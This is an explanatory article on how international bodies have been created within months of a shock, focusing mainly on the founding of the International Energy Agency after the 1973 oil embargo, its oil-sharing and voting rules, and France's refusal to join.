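# International bodies created within months of a shock

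## What counts as an international body created quickly after a shock?

An international body is a standing arrangement between states, with members, tasks and some staff, whether or not it rests on a treaty. Governments usually need years to set one up, but a few times they have done it within months of a shock, meaning a sudden, widely noticed event that shows them a danger or a gap in their arrangements. Arab oil producers began an embargo in October 1973, and by November 1974 a group of oil-importing countries had founded the International Energy Agency. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. That September, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear agency in Vienna, adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents.

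So the oil importers took thirteen months and the nuclear states five. How fast that is depends on what one sets beside it.

### The usual pace

The usual benchmark is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets how far a coastal state's rights extend and who may use the waters and seabed beyond. Delegates from more than 160 states negotiated it from 1973 to 1982. It became binding only on 16 November 1994, a year after Guyana became the sixtieth state to join, according to a United Nations history of the treaty (1998).

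The Law of the Sea convention is an extreme case, though, and comparing the fast ones with it alone makes them look more impressive than they are. The delegates had taken on nearly every use of the sea at once, from fishing and seabed mining to the passage of warships through narrow straits, and states had to accept the result as a package, without reservations. O'Brien and Gowan (2012), in *What Makes International Agreements Work*, sort agreements by breadth (how many problems they take on) and depth (how much they oblige states to change). They argue that agreements that are both broad and deep are hard to negotiate. The Law of the Sea convention was both, while the Chernobyl treaties dealt with little more than warning and help after a nuclear accident.

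The Pandemic Agreement makes a fairer comparison, because it too followed a shock and went through an existing organisation. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. Its member states agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on future pandemics and, according to WHO, adopted it on 20 May 2025. The adopted text lacked an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. In November 2026 governments were still negotiating the annex and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they keep to that date, the text will be complete more than seven years after the emergency was declared.

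Larger sets of treaties give a less dramatic picture than either case. Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, compiled a table called *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, which includes 21 agreements outside that field. Their median time from agreed text to entry into force was 1.86 years. The mean was 3.42 years, so a few slow treaties pull the average up. The sample is small, and the figures exclude the time spent negotiating.

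*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) is a statistical study of a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements with no time limit took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones or ones with an expiry date. The proposed explanation is that a government has more reason to hold out for better terms when it expects to live with a deal indefinitely. Negotiators in a hurry can therefore reach a deal faster by limiting its duration, but the arrangement may lapse when they still need it.

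### From negotiation to entry into force

Much of the delay comes after negotiations end. Once delegates have agreed on a text and adopted it, the treaty opens for signature. A president, prime minister or foreign minister can sign without further formality. Anyone else needs a document of "full powers" from one of those three, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide that UN lawyers wrote for governments.

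In most treaties between many states, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's obligations. It signals that the state intends to become bound later, and it obliges the state in the meantime not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

A state formally agrees to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that governments need time between signing and ratifying to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A parliament's vote to approve a treaty is often called ratification too, but it does not bind the state internationally. The state is bound when it deposits a signed document, the instrument of ratification, with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty. There is generally no deadline for ratifying. A state that never signed can often accede instead, which has the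 same legal effect.

Entry into force is the moment when the treaty becomes binding on the states that have consented to it. The drafters decide what has to happen first, and they have made very different choices:

- For the 1967 protocol on refugees, it was enough that six states joined. The protocol took effect on the day of the sixth accession.
- The Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court, needed sixty states and then a further wait of at least sixty days.
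- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a list of named states, and every one of them must ratify. Any single government on the list can keep the treaty out of force for as long as it likes.

If the drafters write no rule for a treaty's entry into force, the presumption is that every negotiating state must consent. Even the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of these rules, was still not in force more than a decade after signature, as the legal scholar Gamble noted in *Multilateral Treaties*.

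A low ratification threshold is easy for drafters to set and can bring a treaty into force within weeks, but the treaty then binds only the few states that have ratified it. Wide acceptance may come years later, so how fast a treaty looks depends on which of the two is measured. Some treaties also allow provisional application, under which states apply the text before it is binding on them.

### Four things governments produce after a crisis

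Some of what governments create in a crisis can skip these steps. O'Brien and Gowan note that international agreements range from binding treaties to informal action plans, and that either type can create or change an institution. The results after a shock fall roughly into four kinds.

- A new organisation, with its own members and its own secretariat, meaning a permanent staff. The International Energy Agency is the plainest case.
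- A treaty that gives tasks to an existing organisation. The Chernobyl treaties did this: the IAEA took on new duties and no new agency appeared.
- A partnership without legal status. Governments, international agencies and private foundations agree to work together, as they did on COVID-19 vaccines and tests in April 2020. Such a partnership cannot sign a contract in its own name. It depends on a host institution, an existing organisation that lends it legal status, staff, premises or procedures.
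- A political declaration, in which governments state what they intend to do and bind themselves to nothing. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 the IAEA's members settled for an action plan of this sort.

Some cases are hard to classify. During the financial crisis of 2007–08 and its aftermath, the leaders of the G20, a club of large economies, turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a stronger mandate. The Board could be counted as a new organisation or as an old one with a new name. It also began as a passage in a summit declaration, so a declaration that looks empty may be the first step towards a body with a staff and an office.

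Under the test of members, tasks and staff, a new organisation counts as an international body, and so does a partnership with people working for it. A declaration alone does not. A treaty that gives work to an existing organisation does not strictly create a body, but it belongs in the comparison. After Chernobyl, governments needed a duty to warn each other and someone to pass the warnings on, and a treaty of this kind gave them both. Excluding it would leave out perhaps the fastest lawmaking in the group.

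### Three dates for every case

Nine years is only one of the figures given for how long the Law of the Sea took. The United Nations also describes a 15-year process, counting from 1 November 1967, when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly for an international regime for the seabed. The International Seabed Authority's *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at 40* gives "more than 14 years of negotiations". The Authority, which oversees mining on the deep ocean floor, came into being only when the convention entered into force, 27 years after Pardo's speech. These figures are all correct, but they have different start and end points.

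The same confusion over founding dates arises with bodies created quickly, and it matters more there because a few months can separate an unusually fast case from an ordinary one. An organisation that counts its founding from a press conference will look quicker than one that counts from a signing ceremony. A fair comparison requires three dates.

The decision to act is the day governments commit to creating something, for instance in a summit statement or by calling a conference. Pardo's speech would not qualify, since it was one ambassador's request. The formal founding is the day they adopt or sign the text that creates the body or assigns the task. The first real work is the day the body first does the job its members wanted it for, such as passing on a warning or delivering a vaccine. A board meeting to adopt rules of procedure does not count.

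Entry into force may come between the founding and the first work, or well after both if the members have found a way to start early. When a long time passes between the shock and the decision, governments usually disagreed about whether to do anything. A long wait between the founding and the first work is more often due to problems with money and recruitment, or to slow parliaments.

### Focusing events

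A disaster may speed up the creation of an international body by pushing a neglected problem onto governments' agendas. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for this kind of push in 1984, and used it loosely for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to something researchers could measure. His *After Disaster* uses evidence from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

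Under Birkland's 1997 definition, the event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm may come. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which matters politically because officials cannot manage the story beforehand.

The standard example of a focusing event is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill law for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) credit the spill with breaking the deadlock. Many disasters have no such effect. Birkland therefore speaks of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw or what it will lead to.

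Whether COVID-19 counts as a focusing event is disputed. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* presents the pandemic as a prime example, but DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues conclude that it does not meet the definition because experts had expected a pandemic, it struck everywhere, and it went on for years. They do allow that an outbreak can force its way onto the agenda much as a sudden disaster does if case counts climb quickly enough. For the founding of international bodies, this concession matters more than the definition. Governments and health agencies set up a joint scheme within weeks in the spring of 2020. The looser word "shock" is more useful than "focusing event" because it includes the pandemic, which produced one of the quickest cases.

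### Policy windows

Attention alone does not create an international body. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, revises the earlier theory, arguing that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend already under way but does not create a policy by itself.

Kingdon describes what else is needed as three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, problems compete for attention. In the second, specialists work out solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which covers who holds office, what organised interests want, and how officials read the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to use it, and Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs.

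The Financial Stability Board was created when the three streams of problem, solution and politics came together. The problem was clear because banks were failing in several large economies at once. The Financial Stability Forum offered a solution because it already existed and mainly needed enlarging. The politics were favourable because the G20's leaders all felt the same urgency and could decide quickly in a small group. O'Brien and Gowan add that cooperation in the G20 waned after the crisis, once governments no longer felt they shared an urgent problem.

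The policy institute Chatham House compared the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, and concluded that crises speed up the use of existing forums and procedures but rarely create new ones. Three crises are limited evidence for a general rule. If it holds, most "new" bodies founded after a shock should turn out to be old institutions with added duties or a new name.

Opportunities for change after a disaster are also temporary. Birkland describes how supporters of change hurry to attach their proposal to the event while the alarm lasts, and how opponents try to slow the process until the debate has moved from the disaster to the cost of the remedy.

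Kingdon based this on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, where one legislature could settle the matter. A treaty needs favourable politics in many capitals, first when delegates adopt the text and again when each state ratifies it. A government that dislikes a proposed body can sign in the month of the disaster, when refusing would look bad, and then leave the treaty unratified for years.

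## How was the International Energy Agency founded thirteen months after the oil embargo?

War broke out between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria on 6 October 1973, and the Arab oil exporters soon began using oil to put pressure on Israel's supporters. Bösch and Graf (2014) point out in *Reacting to Anticipations* that the 1973 oil crisis was two linked events. The Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC) cut production and refused to supply some countries, while the wider Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members also included Iran and Venezuela, raised the price.

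Arab output fell from about 20.8 to 15.8 million barrels a day, according to the International Energy Agency's 1994 official history. The reference price of a barrel rose from $2.59 to $11.65 by 1 January 1974.

Saudi Arabia and Libya stopped almost all oil deliveries to the United States, and the embargo also covered the Netherlands, Denmark, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa. The exporters classed Britain and France as friends and treated them better. They classed most other countries, including West Germany and Japan, as neutral, and these countries faced production cuts due to grow by 5% every month.

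### The plan nobody used

The importers had prepared for a supply crisis through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 24 industrial countries, which had a scheme for sharing oil among its European members. The scheme would supply ships and aircraft first, then divide 90 per cent of the remaining oil among the countries in proportion to their normal consumption. A committee would distribute the other 10 per cent to countries in serious difficulty. But the scheme could start only if the OECD Council agreed unanimously.

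No government officially proposed starting it. The historian Türk writes in *Kooperation in der Krise?* (2016), a study based on government archives, that when senior officials met in Paris on 25 October, the French, German and Italian delegates warned that a formal decision might provoke the Arab governments into further cuts and cause panic at home. The officials settled for a British compromise under which the oil companies would review the situation among themselves and brief the committee's chairman informally once a month. In practice, the companies decided who got how much oil.

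Ulf Lantzke, a West German official and later the agency's first director, thought lack of information was the decisive reason for the failure. Governments had few figures of their own. Helmut Schmidt, then West Germany's finance minister, complained in March 1974 that his government had depended on the good will of a few oil directors.

Even with better figures, the importers would probably not have agreed, because they wanted different things. In 1973 imported oil covered 62.7% of western Europe's energy consumption and 85.4% of Japan's. The United States produced a great deal of its own oil, so it could risk a confrontation, and it wanted a common front. The Dutch, who were under embargo, also wanted one. The British and French had privileges to lose. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to withdraw to its borders from before the 1967 war, and OAPEC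 dropped the cut it had planned for December. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, who was trying to broker a peace, considered the Europeans' position suicidal appeasement.

The United States had pumped more oil in earlier crises, in 1956, when Egypt closed the Suez Canal, and in 1967, when Arab exporters tried a first embargo. But in January 1970 an American delegate told the OECD's Oil Committee that the country had no spare capacity left. From October 1972 a group of experts tried to extend the oil-sharing scheme to the whole OECD, but the United States refused to put its own production into the pool. The group's report, which came out seven weeks into the war and the embargo, only listed the options.

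### Kissinger's speech and the Washington conference

On 12 December 1973 Kissinger told the Pilgrims Society, an Anglo-American club in London, that the energy crisis could become "the economic equivalent of the sputnik challenge of 1957". He proposed an Energy Action Group of senior officials from Europe, North America and Japan. *Le Monde* compared the speech to the one in which George Marshall had announced American aid for post-war Europe. OECD specialists had already discussed co-operation among oil-consuming countries out of public view, but Kissinger's speech made it a subject for ministers and newspapers.

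The other importers wanted American oil and technology on their side but were afraid of looking like an anti-OPEC bloc. A few days after the speech, European Community leaders meeting in Copenhagen agreed it would be useful to study the problem with other consumers, but within the OECD.

President Nixon sent out invitations on 9 January 1974, and ministers from thirteen consuming countries met in Washington from 11 to 13 February. Kissinger had already threatened European and Japanese ministers in private that if the conference failed, the United States might make its own deals with the producers, leaving everybody else in a weaker position. He also warned the Europeans of growing isolationism in America. At a working dinner on the first evening, Nixon discussed oil together with trade, money and troops, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conference. He spoke of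 the inward-looking mood in his country and promised to resist it. The West Germans, who relied on American troops for their defence, understood the implied link between oil and troops.

The Europeans tried again to move the matter into the OECD. Kissinger refused because he considered energy a political problem and only partly a technical one. One delegation after another accepted his position. Schmidt declared that if he had to choose between Europe and the United States, he would choose the United States, and the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, called him and the other Europeans traitors, according to Schramm's *The Neglected Integration Crisis* (2023). Only France rejected the key passage of the communiqué.

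That passage set up a group of senior officials to work out joint action on saving energy, sharing oil in emergencies, developing other energy sources and conducting research. It did not mention a new organisation, but the communiqué of 13 February is the best candidate for the decision to act. In it, four months after the embargo began, twelve governments committed themselves to negotiate a common programme.

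### What the Americans offered in Brussels

The officials, who called themselves the Energy Co-ordinating Group, met in the Palais d'Egmont in Brussels from early March to November 1974. Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey soon joined the original twelve countries. Roger Ockrent, a Belgian diplomat, chaired the group but died early in the talks, and another Belgian, Etienne Davignon, succeeded him.

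The Americans presented their detailed plan on 12 June. Kissinger had already offered in Washington to share part of America's oil in an emergency. The United States was now ready to include its domestic production in a sharing scheme, which it had refused to do a year earlier. The plan also provided for larger emergency stocks, cuts in consumption and joint work on alternative fuels. Türk notes that these were essentially the areas OECD officials had identified in November 1973. The negotiators therefore had a list of remedies to start from and quickly agreed on the substance.

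In return the Americans wanted the importers to stand together against OPEC, under American leadership. In August 1974 Kissinger told the new president, Gerald Ford, that they had to "find a way to break the cartel" and could not do it without the other consumers. He was also thinking of the previous winter, when importers had bid against each other for oil at almost any price. In a circular to American embassies that December, he blamed this scramble for much of the sharp rise in prices and for dangerous strains in the alliance.

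West Germany imported most of its oil and had no major oil company of its own, so it wanted the emergency scheme to include American production. It also pushed hardest for a permanent information system, under which each government would collect figures from the oil companies on its territory and report them to a common secretariat. The other delegations readily agreed, because many had come to distrust the companies during the crisis.

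Japan was even more exposed. It imported almost all its energy, and the OECD's old scheme covered only Europeans. Any scheme that included Japan and had American oil behind it was an improvement. But both the Japanese and the Germans worried about OPEC's reaction and kept toning down American proposals. They could tell themselves, and the producers, that members were only promising each other to hold stocks, use less oil and share it.

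Historians disagree about how much Kissinger's threats mattered. Türk reports that Graf thinks they were hardly decisive, since most European governments would have joined out of self-interest, while Venn puts more weight on American pressure. The threats and the offer came together in February, so historians cannot fully separate their effects. But the Germans later won the information system, and the Europeans and Japanese got the agency housed where Kissinger had ruled out putting it. Governments that had merely given in would probably have gained less.

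### Why the founders put the agency inside the OECD

The American plan of June included a new international organisation, with a board of foreign and energy ministers, a committee of senior officials to manage crises, and a secretariat. Most of the others objected that a separate organisation of oil-consuming countries would look like a declaration of hostilities. A new office in the OECD would look like a continuation of existing work, and the European Commission already had a recognised place there and could take part.

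The OECD was also an ideal host institution for practical reasons. It had premises, staff, legal status, immunities and good economists and statisticians, so a new agency could start work at once. All the prospective members already belonged to it.

Eight OECD members were not going to join the agency at the start, and under the OECD's voting rule any of them could have obstructed it if it had been an ordinary part of the organisation. The OECD was also more of a think-tank than a crisis manager. The negotiators therefore placed the agency within the OECD but gave it its own rules. The decision that the OECD Council finally adopted made it "an autonomous body within the framework of the Organisation".

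The agency's budget was formally part of the OECD's, which the OECD Council had to approve. But the Council's approval took effect as soon as the countries that had voted for the budget in the agency's own board voted for it again in the Council, so countries outside the agency had no say. The staff likewise formally belonged to the OECD's secretariat but answered to the agency's board.

### Three days in November

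The founders needed a decision of the OECD Council to create the agency and a treaty among the members to set out what it would do. The Council had to act first, because the draft treaty referred to the OECD and contained no clause founding an organisation. If the Council had refused, the negotiators would have had to add such a clause, along with rules on legal personality and immunities.

The outcome was uncertain until shortly before the meeting. France, the OECD's host country, had stayed out of the Brussels talks and could have vetoed the decision. But under OECD rules, a member that abstained did not block a decision and was not bound by it. On 15 November 1974 the Council adopted the text, with Finland, France and Greece abstaining. (Türk names Iceland instead of Finland, but the official history explicitly says that Iceland did not abstain.) Before the vote, some delegates had tried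 to tie the agency more closely to the OECD, for instance by calling it the "Energy Agency of the Organisation". The future members accepted small changes but kept the substance of the text.

On 18 November sixteen countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in Paris. The agency's Governing Board met the same day and adopted the whole programme as its own binding decision. Davignon, who had chaired the Brussels talks, became chair of the board, and many of the same officials took part. Norway, which had also taken part in the Brussels talks, did not join the treaty but soon made a separate agreement with the agency.

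The signatories applied the agreement provisionally from that day, so the agency was founded nine months after the decision to act. The agreement did not enter into force until 19 January 1976, according to the United Nations treaty record.

### Stocks, cuts and sharing

Members promised to hold emergency reserves equal to 60 days of net oil imports, a figure they later raised to 90. They could meet this commitment with stored oil, spare production or the capacity to switch quickly to another fuel. Each member also had to keep a programme ready for cutting consumption at short notice.

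What happened next depended on the size of the shortfall, which the agency measured against the group's consumption in a recent twelve-month period:

- If the group lost at least 7% of its supplies, every member had to cut consumption by 7%, and the members would share the available oil.
- If the loss reached 12%, every member had to cut consumption by 10%, and again they would share.
- If a single country lost more than 7% while the group as a whole did not, that country absorbed a loss of up to 7% of its consumption itself. The others made up the rest in proportion to their consumption.

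The last rule was a response to the selective embargo of 1973. If it had existed then, the Dutch would have had a claim on their neighbours' oil.

Officials had been unwilling to declare an emergency in October 1973. To prevent a repeat, the negotiators took that decision away from ministers as far as they could. The secretariat would establish that a shortfall had occurred or was coming. A committee of senior officials had 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board then had 48 hours to meet and 48 more to stop the process. If it did nothing, the measures took effect, and members had 15 days to carry them out. The procedure could take a little over three weeks. Türk traces the automatic trigger to one of the options OECD officials had discussed in November 1973.

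### The sharing formula, worked through

The formula starts with *permissible consumption*, the amount of oil a country may use after the compulsory cut. The *group supply shortfall* is the group's permissible consumption minus the oil it still has. Each country covers part of that shortfall from its emergency reserves, in proportion to its share of the group's total reserve commitment. A country's *supply right* is its permissible consumption minus this contribution. A country with more oil than its supply right must pass on the excess, and a country with less receives enough to make up the difference.

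In a hypothetical group of three countries, A is large and produces two-thirds of the oil it uses, B is half A's size and imports all its oil, and C is small, also imports all its oil, and has angered the exporters. Together they normally use 1 million barrels a day. The exporters then cut supplies by 100,000 barrels a day, or 10%, with C bearing most of the loss and A none of it.

| Thousand barrels a day | A | B | C | Group |
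|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Normal net imports | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Oil available in the crisis | 600 | 260 | 40 | 900 |
| Permissible consumption (93% of normal) | 558 | 279 | 93 | 930 |
| Drawn from emergency reserves | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| Supply right | 548 | 264 | 88 | 900 |
| Oil received (+) or passed on (−) | −52 | +4 | +48 | 0 |

A shortfall of 10% lies between the two triggers, so each member cuts consumption by 7%. The group may then use 930 but has only 900 available, so the other 30 comes from reserves. Reserve commitments are proportional to imports. A has a third of the group's imports, B half and C a sixth, so they draw 10, 15 and 5. Each member's supply right is its permissible consumption minus its reserve draw.

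After sharing, all three countries consume 93% of their normal amount. Without it, C would have had 40% plus whatever oil it had in storage. Country A, which lost no oil, passes on 52,000 barrels a day. The United States in effect offered to do the same in June 1974, which is why a scheme without it was worth so much less to the others.

A does better under the formula than it may appear, because the burden on reserves depends on imports. A keeps a right to 91% of its normal supply, while the other two keep a right to only 88%. A big producer gives up oil in the crisis but draws down less of its stocks. It is also paid for the oil, at a price that members had to base on comparable commercial sales.

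At 30,000 barrels a day, the group would take 600 days to use half of its reserves of 36 million barrels, or sixty days of imports. At that point the Governing Board had to decide on further measures. A slightly worse shortage could drain the reserves more slowly. Just below a 12% shortfall, the three countries would draw about 50,000 barrels a day from reserves. At 12%, the compulsory cut in consumption rises from 7% to 10%, so the draw falls to 20,000 and drivers and factories bear more of the shortage.

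### Who could stop the trigger

The OECD ordinarily gave each country one vote and required unanimity. The founders kept unanimity for new obligations but chose weighted voting for most other questions. Every member received three votes, and a further 100 were split according to each country's share of the group's oil consumption in 1973. The sixteen founders thus had 148 votes in total, and a normal majority needed 60% of them as well as half of the countries voting.

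The founders set the voting weights so that neither the United States nor the European Community countries as a bloc could pass or block a decision alone. By 1992, when the agency had more members, the United States held 47 of the 166 votes in the treaty's table, Japan 17, Germany 11 and Luxembourg 3. With 28% of the votes, the United States had far more weight than in the OECD Council, but it still needed the support of about half the members.

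Blocking the sharing scheme was harder than passing an ordinary decision. To overrule the secretariat on a general shortfall, a government needed the support of about three-quarters of the members, holding at least 60% of the votes. To deny help to a single country under embargo, it originally needed all members but two. An embargoed country and any two allies could therefore ensure that help continued. Arab exporters had embargoed three of the founders, the United States, the Netherlands and Denmark, in 1973, and together they were just enough to protect any one of them.

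### Embargo or alliance policy?

The IEA's website describes the agency simply as a response to the oil crisis. Türk's *The oil crisis of 1973 as a challenge to multilateral energy cooperation* (2014) treats it as an example of the American struggle to maintain hegemony in the West. Several facts support this reading. Détente with the Soviet Union had loosened the alliance, and Washington and the Europeans had spent much of 1973 quarrelling. Oil gave Kissinger a common opponent against which to unite the allies. In Washington the State Department took charge of relations with the agency, whereas in Bonn the economics ministry did. As late as September 1974, Kissinger told ministers from four allied countries that the West must meet the oil challenge with the same unity it had shown in meeting the Soviet one.

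Alliance policy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans led the alliance before the embargo too. According to *The OECD oil Committee and the international search for reinforced energy-consumer cooperation*, closer co-operation among consumers had been on the international agenda for at least a year and a half when Kissinger spoke in London. Talks made no progress while the Americans refused to include their own oil in a sharing scheme, and they changed their position only after the embargo.

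An embargo alone was not enough to prompt a new agency. Arab exporters had imposed one in 1967, but American wells covered the shortfall and the OECD's existing committee handled the rest. By 1973 the United States had lost that spare capacity, and officials had known this for almost four years. The second volume of the IEA's history attributes the importers' weakness more to years of complacent oil policy than to weak institutions, and Bösch and Graf likewise dispute the idea that the crisis came without warning.

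Türk calls the crisis a "catalyst" in the 2016 article, and the word fits the evidence better than either simple story. The embargo and the price rise explain the timing and, above all, why the Americans changed their minds about sharing oil. American alliance policy had more to do with the form, a separate agency with weighted votes. The Europeans and Japanese would have been content with a stronger OECD committee. It is hard to say how much of the American change of mind came from fear of another embargo and how much from Kissinger's wish to pull the allies back into line, since he gave both reasons in his circular of December 1974.

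Officials had been working on the sharing problem since 1972 at the latest, and measured from there the agency took well over two years.

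## Why did France refuse to join, and what became of its talks with oil producers?

France accepted most of the communiqué that closed the Washington conference in February 1974. It refused the parts that would have tied it to other oil consumers: the joint action programme, three undertakings on economic policy, the group of senior officials and the plans for further meetings. In the *Final Communiqué of the Washington Conference (13 February 1974)*, published by CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration, each of these passages has the footnote "France does not accept this paragraph."

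Michel Jobert, the French foreign minister, explained himself to reporters the same day. He sounds sarcastic in the CVCE archive's translation, *Press conference given by Michel Jobert (Washington, 13 February 1974)*. He said he had come to talk about energy, but the ministers had mostly talked politics. If they wanted to show solidarity, he said, they could have passed the work to the OECD, the International Monetary Fund or the United Nations, which had never behaved "like a club". Jobert wanted a large international conference first, and only then a smaller group to apply its decisions.

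The text he rejected came closer to this than he admitted. Under it, the action programme would build on the OECD's work, and the officials' group was to prepare a conference of consumers and producers "at the earliest possible opportunity". The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the consumers should organise before meeting the producers, as the Americans wanted. The French thought this would spoil the meeting.

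### The case against a consumers' bloc

Jobert had toured the Middle East twice and heard unfriendly questions about the conference. The Germans and the Japanese also feared provoking the producers, and President Nixon privately half agreed with them. "Although it is a confrontation, it would not be a good public position," he told his advisers beforehand, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But the producers did not retaliate. Arab exporters lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, five weeks after the conference, and the one on the Netherlands in July. They did so chiefly because of Kissinger's progress in separating the Egyptian and Israeli armies, but the consumers' new group evidently did not stop them.

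American diplomats believed the French cared most about who led Europe. The State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Bureau of European and Canadian Affairs*, from February 1974, traces French resistance to American "hegemony" to Charles de Gaulle's return to power about fifteen years earlier. The French had some grounds for suspicion. In the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation* from the last day of the conference, Kissinger boasts that everyone else had accepted the American draft "almost verbatim", and Nixon recommends isolating the French.

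France also wanted to keep buying oil on its own terms. Oil covered 73% of its energy needs in 1973, and the Arab exporters treated it as a friend. Before the conference, the French insisted that the Community stay free to make its own deals with producers, according to The Press' *Nixons oil talks France adopts tough attitude* (1974). By the end of 1974, Schramm writes, France had contracts to trade industrial goods, arms and nuclear reactors for oil from Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Saudi Arabia.

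The weakest part of France's case against joining concerned its own contracts with oil producers. Britain made such contracts too and still joined the agency, so membership did not rule them out. Private deals of this kind had also added to the scramble for oil that drove up the price. When a reporter suggested that Jobert was posturing for the Arabs, he replied that France had national interests and defended them as best it could.

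### Eight to one

On 5 February the nine Community governments had agreed on a common mandate for Washington. At France's insistence, it limited the conference to preliminary talks and technical matters and ruled out new formal institutions. A week later all but France accepted the officials' group. Walter Scheel, the West German foreign minister, backed the American plan even though he was speaking for the whole Community as president of its Council. Kissinger told Nixon that the Community had "split apart on it eight to one".

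Jobert said that he had kept to the mandate and hinted that the others had not, and the mandate's wording seems to support him. The Spectator (1974), a British weekly, took his side that April, but few others outside France did. Time's *France Shakes the Foundations* reported that even in France, the pro-government newspaper *Le Figaro* warned of a "European Waterloo". The eight had agreed to a position that they were not prepared to defend once they might lose American oil or troops over it.

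State Department officials noted that, for the first time, France had failed to enforce its veto in Community affairs. France then stayed away from the officials' group in Brussels and objected to the European Commission taking part, but the Commission took part anyway. France briefly proposed a European Energy Agency within the Community instead, but found too little support.

### An abstention and a special agreement

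France abstained in the OECD Council in November 1974, which let the others go ahead. According to the IEA, the French delegate spoke in the debate about the position of non-members and the scope of the agency's work but raised no formal objection.

A veto would probably have left France worse off. The founders could have gone ahead outside the OECD and created something more like the hostile bloc the French had warned about. Inside the OECD, the agency had to report every year to a Council where France had a seat, and any OECD member that could meet the obligations could apply to join later. Finland and Greece, which had also abstained, eventually joined this way, each withdrawing its abstention in a letter to the OECD's secretary-general.

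Norway wanted to be involved, but it had its own oil, and in late 1974 its domestic politics made full membership impossible. The exceptions it needed were too large to write into the treaty or to cover with a reservation, so the agency signed a separate agreement with Norway on 7 February 1975, less than twelve weeks after its board first met.

Norway took on the same rights and duties as a member in four fields: the information system, consultation with oil companies, long-term energy policy and relations with producers. It also paid towards the budget on the same basis. It promised much less on oil sharing. A member's duty to share began automatically in an emergency, but Norway would contribute only "by decision of the Government", adding to its normal deliveries whatever it could free by cutting consumption or using spare production capacity.

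If every country could bargain for such terms, the members could not count on any oil from the scheme. The board therefore endorsed a statement that the agreement was unique and set no precedent, and it required countries that joined later to accept the whole treaty and every decision the board had taken since 1974. In practice Norway behaved like a member. Norwegians chaired the agency's committees, and in January 1991 Norway saved oil and released stocks as part of the agency's response to the Gulf War.

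Terms like Norway's would not have won over Jobert, because the French objected to the group's existence. Norway objected to one obligation, which the agency could suspend for it.

### The conference with the producers

Jobert lost his post after President Pompidou died in April 1974, but his successor, Jean Sauvagnargues, kept the same position. In October, the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed a conference of industrial countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. According to French senator d'Aillières's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (1992), Sauvagnargues argued in November that the agency did nothing about the essential question, the price of oil, which only a dialogue between producers and consumers could settle.

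Ten delegations met in Paris in April 1975 to prepare for a full conference, which they hoped to hold that summer. According to Reuters (1975), seven oil-producing and developing countries took part, and the European Community sent a single delegation for its nine members. The other two delegations came from the United States and Japan. The meeting broke up without agreement on an agenda, because the industrial side wanted to talk mainly about energy, while the seven wanted raw materials, development and finance to have equal weight with energy.

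At a special session of the UN General Assembly in the spring of 1974, developing countries called for a "new international economic order", with better terms for the raw materials they sold. The rise in the oil price gave these demands a force they had lacked. Gosovic and Ruggie (1976), in *On the creation of a new international economic order*, describe how oil diplomacy became increasingly linked to the demands, until both came up at the Paris meeting of April 1975. France had hoped to discuss oil, but the exporters refused to do so without also discussing the rest of the developing world's agenda.

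The Americans then made concessions at the United Nations in September, offering lower tariffs and a more sympathetic attitude to commodity agreements. On 16 September the delegates approved a negotiated resolution by consensus. The ten met again in Paris in October and quickly agreed to call a Conference on International Economic Cooperation, according to Resources, the magazine of an American research institute.

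Ministers opened the conference in Paris on 16 December 1975. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, it had 27 participants, 19 of them developing countries (including the oil exporters), and four commissions, on energy, raw materials, development and finance. The Community again took a single seat, so France had none of its own at the conference it had proposed.

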